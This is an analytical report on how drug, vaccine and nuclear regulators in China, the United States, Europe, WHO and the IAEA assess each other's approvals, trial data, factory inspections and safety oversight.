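Several studies have measured how much later new drugs reach China than other markets. The largest recent one, *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* (Tang and Yang, 2026), covers 361 foreign drugs that China approved between 2010 and 2025. It separates approvals made by the end of 2017, the year China joined the ICH, from later ones. *New Drug Approvals in China* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares approvals in four markets from 2019 to 2023 and groups drugs by whether the foreign approval came before 2021.

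| Median delay in China behind | Tang and Yang: 2010–2017, then 2018–2025 | Yan and colleagues: before 2021, then from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,442 days, then 1,188 | 735 days, then 384 |
| European Union | 1,304 days, then 986 | 795 days, then 132 |
| Japan | 1,025 days, then 774 (not significant) | 169 days, then 203 (not significant) |

The figures in the right-hand column look much better, but part of the improvement is an artefact of the study's cutoff date. A drug that the FDA approved in 2022 was included only if China had approved it by the end of 2023, so slower drugs were left out and the delay could not exceed two years. *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval* gives an extreme example of the same problem. It reports that the median delay for rare-disease drugs fell from 32.3 years for US approvals in 1983–1987 to 1.4 years for those in 2018–2022,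 but the drugs in the second group were approved too recently to have a delay anywhere near 32 years.

Tang and Yang group drugs by the date of Chinese approval, which avoids this but creates an opposite bias. When China clears a backlog of old foreign drugs, their long delays count towards the later period. Su and colleagues, who also grouped drugs by Chinese approval date, found a median delay after the first approval anywhere of 5.1 years in 2011–2013, 7.2 years in 2014–2016 and 5.0 years in 2017–2021. The final drop was not statistically significant and only returned the delay to about its 2011–2013 level.

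Differences between drugs are more informative. Tang and Yang sorted the 279 approvals since 2018 by the evidence behind them:

| Main evidence | Drugs | Median delay behind the US |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-regional trial that included China | 103 | 737.5 days |
| Foreign data only | 94 | 1,069 days |
| Foreign data and a Chinese bridging study | 23 | 1,289.5 days |
| Additional main trials in China | 59 | 2,066 days |

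Drugs that needed new Chinese trials arrived more than three and a half years later than those from multi-regional trials. Some of the gap reflects companies' earlier plans, since a company that includes Chinese hospitals in its global trial probably already intends to launch in China early. Drugs that needed no Chinese patients had the second-shortest delay, partly because many had been on sale abroad for years before China opened this route, mostly for rare diseases and urgent needs. NMPA's *Interpretation of the Announcement of the National Medical Products Administration* reports that the agency has listed 81 foreign drugs as urgently needed and approved 55 of them.

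### ICH entry or domestic reform

No study isolates the effect of joining the ICH, but the timing suggests that domestic reform caused much of the change. The backlog of applications peaked at 22,000 in September 2015. Su and colleagues report that the regulator had eliminated it by the end of 2017 by adding reviewers and simplifying procedures. At that point China had not yet adopted any ICH guidelines as a member. The regulator had also published a draft of the October 2017 decision that March, about three months before it joined the ICH.

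*Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs* attributes China's delay to slow review and late applications. Companies applied late partly because they once had to complete a separate Chinese trial first. In Tang and Yang's figures, the median review became 105 days shorter, while the delay behind the United States fell by 254 days. These medians come from different samples, so the comparison is inexact, but faster review probably accounts for less than half of the improvement. The rest would come from earlier applications. ICH membership may have encouraged these, because its E5 and E17 guidelines gave foreign companies some assurance about which evidence China would accept.

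### Chinese data in the United States

American rules allow the FDA to approve a drug on foreign data alone. The data must apply to American patients and American medical practice, competent investigators must have run the trials, and the FDA must be able to validate the results, by inspection if necessary. E5 has also been American guidance since 1998, when the FDA published it as *E5 Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*.

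The best-known test of these rules was sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly. It is a PD-1 inhibitor, a type of drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. The main trial took place entirely in China and showed that adding sintilimab to chemotherapy delayed the growth of the cancer. In February 2022 the FDA asked its cancer advisers whether to require further trials from the companies to show that the results applied to Americans. The advisers voted 14 to 1 in favour, and the FDA declined to approve the drug the following month.

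The FDA objected that sintilimab's trial, run in one country, did not represent the variety of American patients. It also objected that the control group had received chemotherapy alone, whereas American patients were by then routinely getting a PD-1 inhibitor with it. Those existing drugs had been shown to lengthen life, while sintilimab's trial had mainly measured the time until the cancer grew. The companies had also not consulted the FDA when they designed the trial. The FDA asked for a new multi-regional trial comparing sintilimab with the standard American treatment, with survival as the measure.

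Supporters of the drug replied that PD-1 inhibitors work in much the same way across ethnic groups, so the Chinese results should carry over. They also complained that the FDA had changed its position, because its head of cancer medicine had earlier welcomed Chinese PD-1 inhibitors as cheaper competition. Lilly had promised to price sintilimab below the existing drugs. The biological argument is reasonable, but it addresses only the objection about ethnicity. Even if every patient had been American, the trial would not have shown whether sintilimab was as good as the treatment they could already get. Price matters to patients, but the FDA does not consider it when approving drugs.

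After the refusal, the FDA still approved Chinese drugs and accepted Chinese trial data. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, another Chinese PD-1 inhibitor, on trials run in Asia. The approval was for a cancer of the upper throat that is common in southern China and rare in the United States, where no drug of this type had yet been approved for it. A month later the FDA approved fruquintinib, for bowel cancer, on a Chinese trial and an international one. It approved tislelizumab in March 2024, supported by a multi-regional trial. Yan and colleagues count 11 drugs that China approved before any of the other three markets did, seven of which the United States has also approved.

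In 2025, American policy added concerns that E5 does not cover. In June the FDA stopped new trials that would send Americans' cells to be genetically engineered in China and other countries it called hostile. A bridging study can show whether a drug works in another population, but it cannot settle a dispute over who may hold patients' cells. In September the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a draft executive order that would subject drug companies relying on Chinese trial data to closer FDA review and higher fees. China has its own controls on human genetic material, and Tang and Yang recommend simplifying them so that Chinese hospitals can join global trials sooner.

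## Inspecting drug factories and trial sites on the other country's soil

A regulator that accepts foreign data still needs to know whether the patients existed and whether the factory makes the drug as the application describes. Inspectors have to visit the sites because some problems don't show up in the rules or the data.

The best-known case is heparin, a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. In early 2008 American patients began having sudden, severe reactions to it. Somebody in the Chinese supply chain had bulked out the raw heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance so similar that the standard purity tests of the time did not detect it. RAPS puts the American death toll in 2007 and 2008 at more than 100. A shared test method did not help, because Chinese and American laboratories would both have passed the same bad batch. An inspector might have asked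 where the raw material came from, but no FDA inspector had visited the plant in Changzhou that supplied the heparin, because the agency had confused it with another plant with a similar name.

In July 2018, companies began recalling the blood-pressure drug valsartan because the active ingredient made by Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer, contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. Huahai had changed its chemical process some years earlier, and the new reaction unintentionally produced NDMA as a by-product. Routine tests missed it because nobody had thought to look for it. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated drug every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them.

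An inspector who visited Huahai in May 2017 noted that the company was not properly investigating unexplained results in its own tests, but the FDA left it to correct the problem voluntarily. Recalls later spread to other drugs. Claims Journal (2019) reported that most of the contaminated pills came from India and China, and that a federal auditor told Congress the FDA might never have inspected many of the plants supplying the American market.

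### How the FDA inspects a foreign factory

*Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three main types of inspection. A preapproval inspection checks that a factory can make a new drug as promised and that the data in the application are authentic. A surveillance inspection covers a factory whose drugs are already on sale. A for-cause inspection follows up a specific worry, such as a run of complaints.

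For surveillance inspections, the FDA ranks factories by risk and inspects as many as its staff can, starting with the riskiest. In fiscal year 2019 it had about 4,200 factories in its catalogue and made about 1,700 inspections. More than half of the factories registered to supply the United States are abroad, and nearly 40% of those foreign factories are in India and China. A factory missing from the catalogue will not be selected for inspection. In July 2026 the FDA proposed a rule clarifying when foreign factories must register. RAPS's *FDA proposes rule to ease registration for distributed manufacturers* describes the rule as partly an attempt to make supply chains more visible.

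The FDA usually inspects American factories without warning, but it has given foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) gives the agency's reasons, which include visas, travel, translators, staff safety and the high cost of a wasted trip. In 12 weeks a company can rehearse its staff and rewrite a logbook, though it can't build a new sterile room.

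FDA inspectors also have less legal power abroad than at home. In the United States they present a formal notice of inspection, but Sweeney notes that abroad they do so only at American military facilities. If a factory in Tianjin refuses them entry, the FDA cannot force its way in and can only bar the factory's products from the American market. A 2012 law strengthened this sanction by letting the agency bar the products of any company that delays, denies or limits an inspection. RAPS describes the agency using the law in July 2014 against Beijing Shunxin Meihua Bio-technical, which had refused an inspection.

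Once inside, inspectors watch production, follow individual batches through the records and examine the laboratory's instruments and computers. At the end they give the company a written list of observations, called a Form 483, and the company normally has 15 working days to reply. Officials in the United States then decide whether to take no action, leave the corrections to the company, or act themselves.

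Fierce Pharma's *How 2 FDA citations complicate Hengrui, Elevar’s push* describes these steps for a plant owned by Hengrui, a large Chinese drug company. A routine inspection on 7–15 April produced 11 observations. On 29 May the inspections office recommended official action. On 9 July, 12 weeks after the inspection ended, officials met to discuss the case and consider whether acting might cause a drug shortage.

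If the FDA does act, it usually starts with a public warning letter listing the violations, which can delay approval of other drugs from the same plant. More severely, it can issue an import alert, under which border officials may detain a company's shipments without examining them first. The FDA can also penalise companies that give inspectors only partial access. Tianjin Darentang, a maker of herbal and other medicines, received a warning letter after it admitted inspectors in March 2024 but withheld full production records and blacked out ingredient weights in the translations it supplied (RAPS, 2024). Two Chinese ingredient makers received warning letters in 2026 for refusing to send records the FDA had requested, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

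### Altered and invented records

Data integrity means that records are complete, consistent and accurate, so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. Each entry should show who made it and when, and the company should keep the original. A factory that omits these details or discards originals breaks the rules even if it hasn't made up any data.

Suppose a batch of tablets is slightly impure and has a 30% chance of passing any one purity test. A dishonest laboratory tests it up to five times, stops at the first pass and deletes the failures. If the tests' errors are independent, the batch has an 83% chance of passing (1 − 0.7⁵). The result in the file is a real measurement, so a foreign statistician looking for signs of fabrication will find none.

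Inspectors can find deleted tests because modern laboratory instruments keep an audit trail, a log of every run with the time and the user's name. If the log lists five runs and the file reports one, the company must account for the other four. Inspectors also look for shared passwords, computer clocks that somebody has turned back, and machines with the audit trail switched off. To catch invented paper records, they compare signatures with attendance sheets and check whether the factory bought enough raw material for the batches it says it made. At a trial site, they compare the forms sent to the drug company with the hospital's charts and count the unused pills.

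European inspectors find similar problems. Fierce Pharma's *EMA cites another China plant for manufacturing, data flaws* describes a Polish inspection of Chengdu Okay Pharmaceutical, an ingredient maker in Sichuan, which found 21 deficiencies, five of them critical. The deficiencies included problems with data integrity.

China itself carried out the largest check of Chinese trial data. On 22 July 2015 the CFDA told companies with 1,622 pending drug applications to recheck their trial data and withdraw any application they could not vouch for. Its inspectors would then visit, and companies that had left false data in their applications would face penalties. Within a year companies had withdrawn more than 1,100 applications, over two-thirds of the total. Not all of these applications were fraudulent. Some companies had lost records or kept them badly, and others probably decided that a weak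 product was not worth the risk of an inspection.

No foreign regulator could have carried out this check, because it depended on the CFDA's power to threaten every applicant at once and to send inspectors to any hospital in the country without visas. The check also helped China abroad, and Bollyky (2026), in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, lists the crackdown on falsified data among the steps China took to attract foreign companies' trials.

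### When inspectors cannot get in

The FDA opened offices in China in 2008, but *FDA plans significant increase of GMP Inspections in China* reports little progress afterwards. One obstacle was visas. In December 2013 the White House announced that China had agreed to a "substantial increase" in American food and drug inspectors stationed there. Two months later China was still withholding the visas (Gaffney, *FDA*, 2014). According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Inspection Growth In China Stymied By Visa Issues*, the agency had money for ten drug inspectors and seven food inspectors but no visas for them.

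The FDA also had too few investigators of its own. GAO found that in November 2021 the agency had filled only 12 of the 20 posts in its team of drug investigators who work solely on foreign inspections, and 10 of 15 in its China and India offices. Investigators were leaving because of the travel, the pay and the workload. In 2024 GAO recommended that the FDA deal with the remaining reasons investigators leave. The FDA replied in March 2026, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

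The pandemic then stopped almost all foreign inspections. The FDA made three between March and October 2020 and 18 in the following six months, according to *US Gov. Office asks FDA to improve Foreign Inspection Program*. By fiscal year 2023 it was back up to 621, though its total at home and abroad was still 36% below 2019. China reopened later than most countries. The FDA approved the Chinese cancer drug tislelizumab in March 2024, 20 months after its own target date, a delay that Pink Sheet's *Closed-Loop Inspections?* attributes to China's travel restrictions.

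As travel resumed, European inspectors had a new reason to avoid visiting China. The country's revised anti-espionage law, in force since July 2023, extends beyond state secrets to any documents or data that bear on national security and interests, which could include the material inspectors routinely collect. *China tightens Counterespionage Law* reports that the law's exit bans can apply to foreigners, and that some European inspectorates had unofficially suspended their visits.

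By August 2024 four German states had stopped routine inspections in China, according to The Pharma Letter's *Germany fears drug shortages due to new Chinese spying laws* (2024). The head of a German industry association told a broadcaster that inspectors feared arrest (Euronews, 2024). CPHI Online's *Western pharma groups warn of supply disruptions over China anti-spy law* found no case of China detaining a Western drug inspector, although China had arrested an executive of the Japanese company Astellas.

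Europe bore most of the harm. Drugs and ingredients from China need a European certificate of good manufacturing, and these certificates expire without inspections. German companies supported the inspectors' decision to cancel trips but warned that it could cause shortages. European inspections of Chinese plants had already fallen from 72 in 2015 to 39 in 2017, according to figures reported by RAPS, so the law does not explain every missing inspection.

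### Surprise visits and trial sites

The FDA began testing unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 the pilot had covered 28 inspections in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand the practice to foreign factories generally. In support, it said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign plants had time to prepare. It also planned to clarify when investigators should refuse hotels and cars arranged by the companies they inspect.

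Miller and Zeta's *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* gives results for the FDA's two largest foreign targets. The numbers of unannounced visits below are calculated from its percentages.

| FDA office | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026, part of the year |
|---|---|---|
| China | 192 inspections, 19% unannounced (about 36) | 114 inspections, 61% unannounced (about 70) |
| India | 139 inspections, 47% unannounced (about 65) | 76 inspections, 87% unannounced (about 66) |

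The number of surprise visits in China roughly doubled by the end of the year. The Chinese government may still know about these visits in advance, however, because inspectors who fly in from the United States need visas. Inspectors who already live in China avoid this problem, so the resident posts are more valuable than their small number suggests.

Trial sites get far less attention than factories. Bollyky cites a study of 2,732 FDA inspections of clinical trials between January 2016 and July 2023, of which 93% took place in the United States and only 20 inspections in China. He also reports that China's share of new trials worldwide had reached roughly 30% by 2024. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap, since many Chinese trials never form part of an American application. His stronger point is that when a company runs an early trial under Chinese permission alone, the FDA may not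 learn of it until the company submits the results, after the patients have already taken the drug.

In August 2026, after reports of three deaths in Chinese gene therapy trials, two Republican congressmen asked the FDA to reject clinical data from China unless the agency had recently audited the trial site, BioSpace reported. Another study that Bollyky cites counted 45 FDA inspections of Chinese trials in about fourteen and a half years, or roughly three a year. At that rate, the congressmen's condition would exclude nearly all Chinese data, regardless of quality.

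The FDA did not adopt the proposal. Instead, its *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), published that September by four senior officials, reminded companies of the existing rule that the agency must be able to validate foreign data, and told them to treat a site the FDA cannot inspect as a serious risk to their application. According to BioSpace, the agency has added trial inspectors at its China office. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) reports that the FDA plans more foreign inspections, including of phase 1 trials.

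The House Select Committee on the CCP's *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) made one refusal public in November 2026. Few governments would willingly let a rival's officials copy records in a military hospital, so a company that wants American approval would do better to run its trial elsewhere.

### Chinese inspectors abroad

China inspects foreign factories too. *China* (Tao, 2018), an article for food and drug lawyers, reports that the country's overseas inspections rose more than sixfold between 2011 and 2016. In 2016 its drug regulator, the CFDA, made 49 inspections in 19 countries and found 117 deficiencies, 18 of them major and three critical. The critical ones involved unreliable records and production that did not match the approved process. China suspended four drugs, made in Austria, Japan, Italy and India.

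Chinese inspectors therefore look for much the same faults as American ones, and either country can pressure a foreign factory by threatening to deny it access to the home market. Each government can inspect the other's factories without trusting the other's regulator, but it must also let foreign officials in. Being able to send its own inspectors in return may make that easier to accept.

### What the United States and Europe had to check

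Regulators that trust each other's inspectors can skip many of these trips. In 1998, the United States and the European Union signed a mutual recognition agreement covering drug factory inspections, but they did not put it into practice during its three-year trial period. A 2012 American law gave the FDA clearer authority to recognise foreign inspections, provided it judged the foreign regulator capable of meeting American requirements. The two sides resumed serious work on the agreement in 2014.

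The checking was laborious because the FDA had to assess each member state's inspectorate separately, while the EU had only the FDA to assess. The FDA examined each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, inspector training and a sample of inspection reports. Its staff also observed European audits, in which officials from two countries examine a third country's inspectorate. The revised agreement took effect in November 2017 with eight member states. The last of the 28 joined in July 2019, 21 years after the original signing and five after the work resumed. Either side may still send its own inspectors if it sees a reason to.

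GAO reports that since 2020 the FDA has also used European inspection reports on factories outside Europe, including in China and India. The FDA can therefore rely on a German inspector's report on a factory in Sichuan, so when German inspectors stop travelling, the FDA loses information too.

The FDA has no such agreement with China, so American inspectors visit Chinese factories that the NMPA has already inspected, and Chinese inspectors visit American factories that the FDA has already inspected. To reach an agreement, FDA staff would have to watch Chinese inspectors work, read their reports in full and see how they treat a large domestic company that breaks the rules. Chinese officials would expect to do the same in the United States. Even American inspectors' findings vary a good deal. In June 2024 the chairs of a House committee and two of its subcommittees complained of "tremendous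 variation in inspection outcomes" in the FDA's foreign programme, according to Pharma Manufacturing.

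## The WHO listing of Sinopharm and Sinovac vaccines and who recognised it

Two regulators that don't trust each other's inspectors can sometimes both use the findings of an outside body. In 2021 WHO inspected the factories and reviewed the trials for two Chinese COVID-19 vaccines, one from state-owned Sinopharm and one from Sinovac, a private company, and put both on its emergency list. By the end of November the United States and Britain were admitting travellers who had taken them, but neither country ever approved the vaccines for use at home.

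### How the emergency listing works

WHO created an early version of the procedure during the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, when it received two applications for Ebola vaccines and listed neither. The current version is for products that are still unlicensed when an emergency begins. WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022) explains that in an emergency people may tolerate less certainty about safety and efficacy than usual.

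The manufacturer submits a dossier, which for both Chinese vaccines followed the ICH's Common Technical Document. WHO's inspectors read any existing reports on the factory and visit it if necessary. Outside experts, some of them from national regulators, then study the data, send the company questions and review its risk management plan, which sets out how it will look for side effects once the vaccine is in use. A separate advisory group weighs the benefits against the risks and makes a recommendation to WHO, which decides. The first review usually takes about a month for applications submitted during an emergency. A listing generally lasts 12 months before WHO reassesses it, and the company must meanwhile finish its trials and work towards a full licence.

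The experts must declare conflicts of interest and may not take instructions from any government. But each vaccine also has a national regulator of record, which oversees the product and shares information with WHO. For the Sinopharm and Sinovac vaccines, this was China's NMPA. A government that completely distrusted the NMPA would therefore have some reason to discount WHO's conclusion, though WHO also checked a good deal itself.

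The listing binds no government, and WHO describes the decision to allow a listed product as the "sole prerogative" of each member state. UN buyers depended on it much more, because WHO made listing a condition of supply through COVAX, the UN-backed programme that provided vaccines mainly to poorer countries. In July 2021 Gavi, the alliance that bought vaccines for COVAX, agreed to buy up to 550 million doses from the two companies. Countries without a strong regulator could also use WHO's review to speed up their own approval. WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) counted 45 countries and jurisdictions that had authorised Sinopharm's vaccine before the listing.

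### What WHO checked and changed

WHO inspectors, joined by South African experts, visited Sinopharm's Beijing plant on 8–12 February 2021 and Sinovac's on 15–18 February, at a time when the FDA was making few inspection trips. Officials from China's national drug regulator, the NMPA, and from Beijing's drug authority observed the visits.

The inspectors found no critical deficiencies at either plant, but they found five major ones at each. Sinopharm's covered 41 issues, including contamination risks and poor practice by staff in sterile rooms (WHO's *Recomendación para una lista de uso de emergencia de COVID-19 Vacuna BIBP*, the Spanish text of its assessment). Sinovac's covered 48 issues, including poor records and incomplete evidence that the sterile filtration worked (WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing of COVID-19 Vaccine (Vero Cell), Inactivated* (2021)). WHO accepted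 both companies' corrections in April and said it would inspect again within a year.

WHO also turned down Sinovac's request for a 24-month shelf life and allowed 12 months, the period covered by the company's stability data. Sinovac's risk plan listed no important identified risks, so WHO added anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The company's routine safety monitoring relied on reports from within China, and WHO asked for evidence from poorer countries in several regions. Sinovac accepted twelve commitments, including monthly safety reports and studies of older people.

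WHO listed Sinopharm's vaccine on 7 May 2021, "a first for a Chinese vaccine" (Keaten, 2021, *WHO panel OKs emergency use of China's Sinopharm vaccine*). It listed Sinovac's on 1 June.

### The trial evidence

Both vaccines contain killed virus, and both companies ran their main trials outside China. Volunteers received two doses of vaccine or placebo, and researchers counted symptomatic COVID-19 cases that began at least 14 days after the second dose. Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine reduced the rate of such cases.

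| Trial | People analysed | Cases, vaccine and placebo | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinopharm: UAE, Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan | 27,530 | 21 and 95 | 78.1% (64.9–86.3) |
| Sinovac: Brazil | 9,823 | 85 and 168 | 50.7% (35.9–62.0) |
| Sinovac: Indonesia | 1,620 | 7 and 18 | 65.3% (19.0–85.1) |
| Sinovac: Turkey | 10,030 | 9 and 32 | 83.5% (65.4–92.1) |

Sinopharm's result is fairly solid for healthy adults under 60, although only about one participant in six was a woman. Median follow-up was 35 days in the first analysis, which WHO considered too short, and 112 days in the second. Estimated efficacy against hospitalisation was 78.7%, but this was based on 17 cases and had a confidence interval of 26.0% to 93.9%.

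Sinovac's three results are harder to interpret. The Indonesian figure could differ from the other two by chance, since its confidence interval overlaps both of theirs, but chance probably doesn't explain the gap between Brazil and Turkey. WHO called the reasons unclear. All the Brazilian volunteers were health workers, compared with about a tenth of the Turkish ones, so heavier exposure to the virus may have contributed to the gap. Sinovac had also given the doses two weeks apart to protect people sooner, although a four-week gap had produced more antibodies in its early studies. WHO at first received very little data from Turkey, and when it asked for more, it received a draft paper that had not been peer reviewed.

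The largest gap in the evidence concerned older people, who were the most likely to die of COVID-19. Sinopharm's trial analysed 415 people aged 60 or over, and none fell ill in either the vaccine or the placebo group, so the trial could not estimate efficacy for that age group. Sinovac's Brazilian trial analysed 419 older people and found six cases, two in the vaccine group and four in the placebo group.

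There was also little evidence on people with other illnesses. Among people with diabetes in Sinopharm's trial, two vaccinated people and six on placebo fell ill. This gives an efficacy of 63.7%, but the confidence interval ran from −79.8% to 92.7%, so the vaccine could have been highly protective or could have raised the risk of illness. WHO's advisers had high confidence in the vaccine's efficacy for adults under 60, low confidence for older adults and very low confidence for people with other illnesses. In Brazil, Sinovac's vaccine was about as effective in people with other conditions as in people without them, but the trial excluded people whose conditions were not well controlled. Neither company had tested its vaccine in pregnant women.

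Studies of people vaccinated outside the trials filled part of the gap. In a Chilean study of 10.2 million people, Sinovac's vaccine cut hospital admissions among those aged 60 and over by 85%. A Brazilian study of people over 70 estimated the vaccine's protection against symptomatic disease at 42% overall and only 28% for those aged 80 or more. For Sinopharm's vaccine, a study in Bahrain estimated 91% protection in people aged 60 and over. These studies were much better than nothing, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because people who choose vaccination may differ from those who don't.

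WHO then gave two different answers about age. Its advisory group on listing limited both vaccines to people aged 18 to 59, but its immunisation advisers, who recommend how countries should use vaccines, set no upper limit. Health Policy Watch's *Chinese Sinopharm Vaccine Gets WHO Green Light* reported that their chair, Alejandro Cravioto, argued there was "no reason to think that the vaccine would behave differently" in older people. His claim was too strong, since older volunteers had produced weaker antibody responses to both vaccines. The recommendation was still sensible for a country with no other vaccine for its oldest citizens. The listing group had to write a label that the trials could support, while the immunisation advisers had to consider the risk to people left unvaccinated. As of May 2024, WHO (2024) listed Sinopharm's vaccine for everyone aged 3 and over, but still limited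 Sinovac's to ages 3 to 59.

### Recognition at the border

Regulation (EU) 2021/953 established the European Union's digital COVID certificate and applied from 1 July 2021. Under Article 5(5), a member state that waived travel restrictions for vaccinated people had to do so for anyone whose vaccine had EU-wide marketing authorisation. It could choose whether to do the same for vaccines that were on WHO's list or that a single member state had authorised. Hungary had authorised Sinopharm's vaccine nationally in January 2021, so a Hungarian vaccinated with it could hold a valid EU certificate that some other member states did not accept.

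The United States went further. From 8 November 2021, Presidential Proclamation 10294 barred most unvaccinated foreigners from arriving by air, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which set the detailed rules, accepted any vaccine that either the FDA or WHO had cleared. England began to recognise both Chinese vaccines for arriving travellers on 22 November, under its international travel regulations.

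None of this changed which vaccines doctors could give domestically. The FDA, the British regulator and the European Commission never authorised either vaccine. The main exception within the EU was Hungary, which issued its own national authorisation.

### China and foreign mRNA vaccines

China was also unwilling to approve Western vaccines. The German company BioNTech, whose mRNA vaccine Pfizer sold in most of the world, had a Chinese partner, Fosun Pharma. Fosun supplied the vaccine to Hong Kong and Macau and ran a trial in mainland China, but the NMPA never approved it for the general public there. In November 2022, during a visit by the German chancellor, China agreed to let foreign residents have it. In March 2023, China authorised an mRNA vaccine from a domestic company, CSPC.

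China also used its border rules to favour its own vaccines. In March 2021 its embassies in several countries began offering simpler visa procedures to people who had taken a Chinese-made vaccine. These included its embassy in the United States, where hardly anyone could get a Chinese-made vaccine.

### Why neither side approved the other's vaccines

Western regulators had good medical reasons to hesitate. The mRNA vaccines had shown efficacy of about 95% in their main trials, and by mid-2021 the United States and Britain had plenty of vaccine. Comparison with the Chinese vaccines is rough, because the trials took place in different countries and against different variants, but it does not favour them. Data on older people were also slow to arrive. Sinopharm gave WHO more of these data in January 2022, eight months after the listing.

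A simpler explanation is procedural. A regulator cannot license a vaccine without an application, and there is no public record that either company sought American approval. The European Medicines Agency began a rolling review of Sinovac's vaccine in May 2021, examining data as they arrived, but the review never led to an authorisation. The companies have little reason to seek approval now, because WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) describes the updated vaccines as mRNA or protein-based, and neither Chinese vaccine is of those types.

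Two decisions count against a purely political explanation of who recognised the Chinese vaccines. The EU's travel rule let member states refuse Covishield, an Indian-made version of AstraZeneca's vaccine, as well as the Chinese vaccines, but required them to accept AstraZeneca's European-made version. India was not a rival of the EU, and the vaccine was essentially the same, but Covishield had no EU authorisation. The rule therefore followed the EU's own licensing decisions and did not single out China. The United States also admitted people with Chinese vaccines, even though its relations with China were poor at the time.

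The political explanation fits China's conduct better. Neither weak efficacy nor the lack of a local partner can explain why China refused BioNTech's vaccine. The vaccine had to be stored below −60°C, while the Chinese ones kept in an ordinary refrigerator. That was a reason to build a mass campaign around domestic vaccines, but a poor reason to deny BioNTech's to a Shanghai hospital with a suitable freezer. The most likely motive seems to be protecting domestic manufacturers or national prestige, though this is an inference because the NMPA never published its reasons.

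### Accepting a verdict for one purpose

When the United States admitted travellers based on WHO's list, it accepted a foreign body's final decision, the highest of the four levels, with no review of its own. It did not accept that decision at all for domestic use. The two positions are consistent because a mistake in authorising a vaccine for domestic use would do far more harm than a mistake in admitting a traveller.

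Suppose, as an invented figure, that 500 of every 100,000 travellers would be infected if none were vaccinated. A vaccine with 51% efficacy would leave 245 infected and one with 95% would leave 25, a difference of 220 people. The United States also required a negative test before departure. Turning these travellers away would not have given them a better vaccine. But a government that had enough mRNA vaccine and still used the weaker one at home would have accepted nearly ten times as many cases among the people who took it, and would have been accountable for those cases.

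The purpose an assessment serves therefore matters as much as the evidence behind it, and a neutral assessment is most useful where there would otherwise be none. COVAX had no regulator of its own and border officials could not review a clinical trial, but the FDA could, so it had little need for WHO to do so.

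## Nuclear safety standards and the peer review of China's regulator

WHO assessed two vaccines, but outside experts can also assess the regulator that approves a product. Nuclear regulators call this peer review. Officials from several countries examine another country's regulator against agreed standards and recommend changes, but cannot enforce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, writes the standards and organises the reviews. China invited review teams in 2010, 2016 and 2025, and each team included American and British regulators.

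### The standards and their legal force

Article III of the IAEA's statute, cited in its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines* (2013), authorises the agency to set safety standards and provide for their application. The standards have three tiers. The top tier is the Safety Fundamentals, a short document that the agency published in 2006. Its objective is to protect people and the environment from radiation "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities", and it lists ten principles, the first of which gives the main responsibility for safety to whoever runs the facility. The second tier, the Safety Requirements, turns the principles into conditions. For example, the government must expressly assign that responsibility to the operator. The third tier, the Safety Guides, recommends ways to meet the requirements.

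IAEA staff and outside experts draft each standard. Committees of national regulators review the draft, member states comment on it, and a commission of senior officials endorses the result. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, must also approve the Fundamentals and the Requirements. China takes part in the committees, so it helps write the standards that reviewers later apply to it.

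The IAEA's safety standards bind the agency in its own operations and bind states in projects that it assists. Otherwise, a state has to follow them only if it writes them into its own law or accepts them in a treaty. IAEA members never gave the agency power to license or shut down civilian reactors, and each government remains responsible for the reactors on its territory.

The agency is better known for safeguards, its checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These do rest on binding agreements, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of every member without nuclear weapons. By mid-2025 only three such members had no comprehensive agreement in force (IAEA, 2025). Safeguards inspectors measure nuclear material and compare it with a country's declarations, and the board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic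 Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) assessed whether Iran might have undeclared material. Safety reviewers have no comparable powers, and they look for problems such as too few inspectors or an outdated regulation.

### What changed after Chernobyl

The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. By then, a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That August, Soviet scientists described the accident at length to foreign experts at the IAEA, though they blamed the operators too much and the reactor's design too little. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries that have had one.

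The IAEA had begun sending teams to review individual power stations a few years earlier. The United States hosted one in 1987 and the Soviet Union in 1988. In 1989 the companies that run nuclear plants met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organises its own reviews. Both blocs had a selfish reason to take part, because fallout crosses borders and an accident in one country can turn voters against nuclear power in another. Civilian power stations were also easier to open to a rival than weapons plants.

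The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and took effect in 1996, with China among its first parties. It covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a regulator that is effectively separated from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Every three years the parties report on their own safety arrangements, question each other in writing and discuss the answers in Vienna.

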